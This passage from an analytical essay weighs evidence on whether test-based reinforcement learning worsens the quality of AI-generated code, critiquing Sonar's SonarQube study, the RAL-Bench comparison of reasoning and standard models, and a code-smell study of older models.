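*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), a preprint from Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube, reports that models with higher Pass@1 scores did not reliably have fewer issues in the code that passed. Kadam summarizes a related analysis of Java assignments, in which a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but had more severe bugs.

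Both sides used SonarQube, so the choice of analyzer does not explain the disagreement, but the choice of programs might. Sonar counted issues only in solutions that passed, and a stronger model passes more of the hard tasks, which need longer programs. Suppose two models write exactly like o3 in the table, but one solves only easy problems and the other solves equal numbers of easy and hard ones. The first would average 0.69 issues per passing program and the second 1.44. An effect like this could cancel out a real improvement in the stronger model's code.

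A rise in average severity is also ambiguous, because it can result from having fewer minor bugs. If a model makes 100 bugs, 10 of which are severe, and its successor makes 50, 10 of which are also severe, the severe share doubles from 10% to 20% even though the successor's code is better. Severity could also rise because models write more ambitious code, as Cannavale and colleagues suggest for the memory errors in newer GPT and Claude models.

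Sonar also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* recommends static analysis to guard against the flaws it reports, and its example is Sonar's own product, SonarQube. Kadam treats Sonar's data as background rather than evidence. The results are still a useful warning that a higher test score does not guarantee fewer flaws in passing code, but they are too ambiguous to outweigh Kadam's broader comparison of newer models.

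### Reasoning models and standard models

Another way to look for an effect of training is to compare reasoning models, which have usually had a lot of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, with standard models, which have usually had less. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows this comparison with its benchmark, RAL-Bench. Each of 16 models had one attempt at writing each of 38 complete applications from a short description and a list of the modules that the tests expect. Reasoning models reportedly averaged 49.57% for non-functional quality, compared with 52.25% for standard models.

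The difference is small, and the score is hard to interpret. It is a weighted sum,

score = 0.36 × maintainability + 0.24 × security + 0.16 × robustness + 0.12 × efficiency + 0.12 × resource use,

where each part runs from 0 to 1. The maintainability part compares the program's Maintainability Index with that of the original human project. If the ratio of the two is *q*, this part is *q* / (1 + *q*), so a program that exactly matches the original gets only 0.5. The security part is 1 if an analyzer finds no high-risk issues. The other three parts depend on running the program.

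An application that does nothing can therefore score higher than the average for either group of models, even though it fails every test that runs it. If its index is 100 and the original's is 25, then *q* is 4, the maintainability part is 0.8, and with no high-risk issues the score is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.24 = 0.53. A gap of less than three points could come from differences in how often the applications ran, or in how long their files were, as easily as from careless coding.

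Even a perfect score would not isolate the effect of training on tests, because the two groups of models also differ in size, age, developer and training data. Many standard models have also had some reinforcement learning on code. Any difference might also come from the reasoning that reasoning models do when they answer. The comparison fits the claim that test-based training neglects quality, but it fits several other explanations equally well.

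### Code smells before large-scale test-based training

Code from older models shows which flaws existed before test-based training became a major stage of model development. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT, Codex and Falcon on Java tasks from textbooks and Stack Overflow. The study counted *code smells*, signs that a program may be hard to maintain, and compared the counts with those for solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers.

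Code from all four models had more smells than the human solutions, by 42% for Falcon, 62% for Gemini Pro, 65% for ChatGPT and 85% for Codex. The average increase was 73% for smells in the details of the code and 21% for smells in its design. The increase was greater on complex tasks and on topics such as object-oriented programming.

Training on tests at the scale of 2025 cannot have caused these flaws. The larger increase on harder tasks fits a capability gap, but the ranking of the models does not fit well. Codex, which was built for programming, did worst, and Falcon, a general model, did best. Falcon may just have written simpler or less complete programs.

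The flaws also seem to come partly from human code. Paul and colleagues found that the models' code had the most smells in the kinds of task where the human solutions did too. They also cite an earlier study in which the most common smells in the training data were the most common ones in the models' output. In another study they cite, researchers removed most of the smells from a set of Python training code and fine-tuned two models on the result, which reduced the smells in the models' own code by about 80%. Fine-tuning on clean code could also reduce smells that had another cause, but together these findings make a good case that the models learned some of the smells from human code.

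They do not show whether later training on tests made the smells more or less common. Comparing the 63% average excess with Kadam's issue counts would not answer this, because the 63% is relative to human solutions in Java, while Kadam's counts are absolute rates for different tasks.
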